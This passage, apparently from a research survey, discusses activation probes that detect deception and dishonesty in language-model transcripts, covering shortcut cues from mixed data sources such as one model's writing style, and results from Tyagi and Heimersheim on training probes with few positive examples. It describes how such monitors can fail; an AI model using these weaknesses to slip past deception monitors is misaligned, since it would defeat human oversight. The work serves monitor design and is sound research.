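Mixing sources can make a shortcut less useful without removing it. Suppose a cue always matches the label in one family and is unrelated to it in 27 others of the same size. It then matches the label in 51.8% of all transcripts, so using it everywhere barely helps a probe. But a flexible probe can learn to recognise that one family and use the cue only there. Mixing also doesn't remove a cue that all the families share. One candidate is the style of Gemma 3 27B, since it and a modified version wrote 47% of the replies, including most of the deceptive ones that the researchers inserted. The good results on other models' transcripts make it unlikely that the probes depend much on this style. Reversing a suspected cue, as von Klinski and colleagues did with obedience, would be a more direct test.

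### Very few positive examples

Balanced collections require many examples of the behaviour, and real misalignment may provide only a handful. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tests whether plentiful negative examples can make up for this. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam in the Enron e-mail collection and dishonest answers in MASK. For each number of positives, they compared training on an equal number of negatives with training on all the negatives available (1,750 e-mails or 340 answers). They also tested the spam probes on text messages, which were unlike any of the training data. The table shows the average change from using the extra negatives for the five best probes, with recall measured at a 1% false-alarm rate.

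| Test data | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron e-mails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives help on familiar data when positives are scarce, but they don't reliably help on text messages. They all come from Enron, so the probe learns nothing from them about ordinary text messages. For a monitor, this suggests collecting harmless examples from many deployments instead of more from the same one.

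Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam from the few real examples. Doubling the spam examples this way raised the AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the real examples. Increasing the spam examples ten- or twentyfold reduced performance, perhaps because the probes had begun to detect the language model's style, a risk that the synthetic dialogues in *AgentDecept* share. Having the same model write harmless e-mails too would stop that style from predicting the label.
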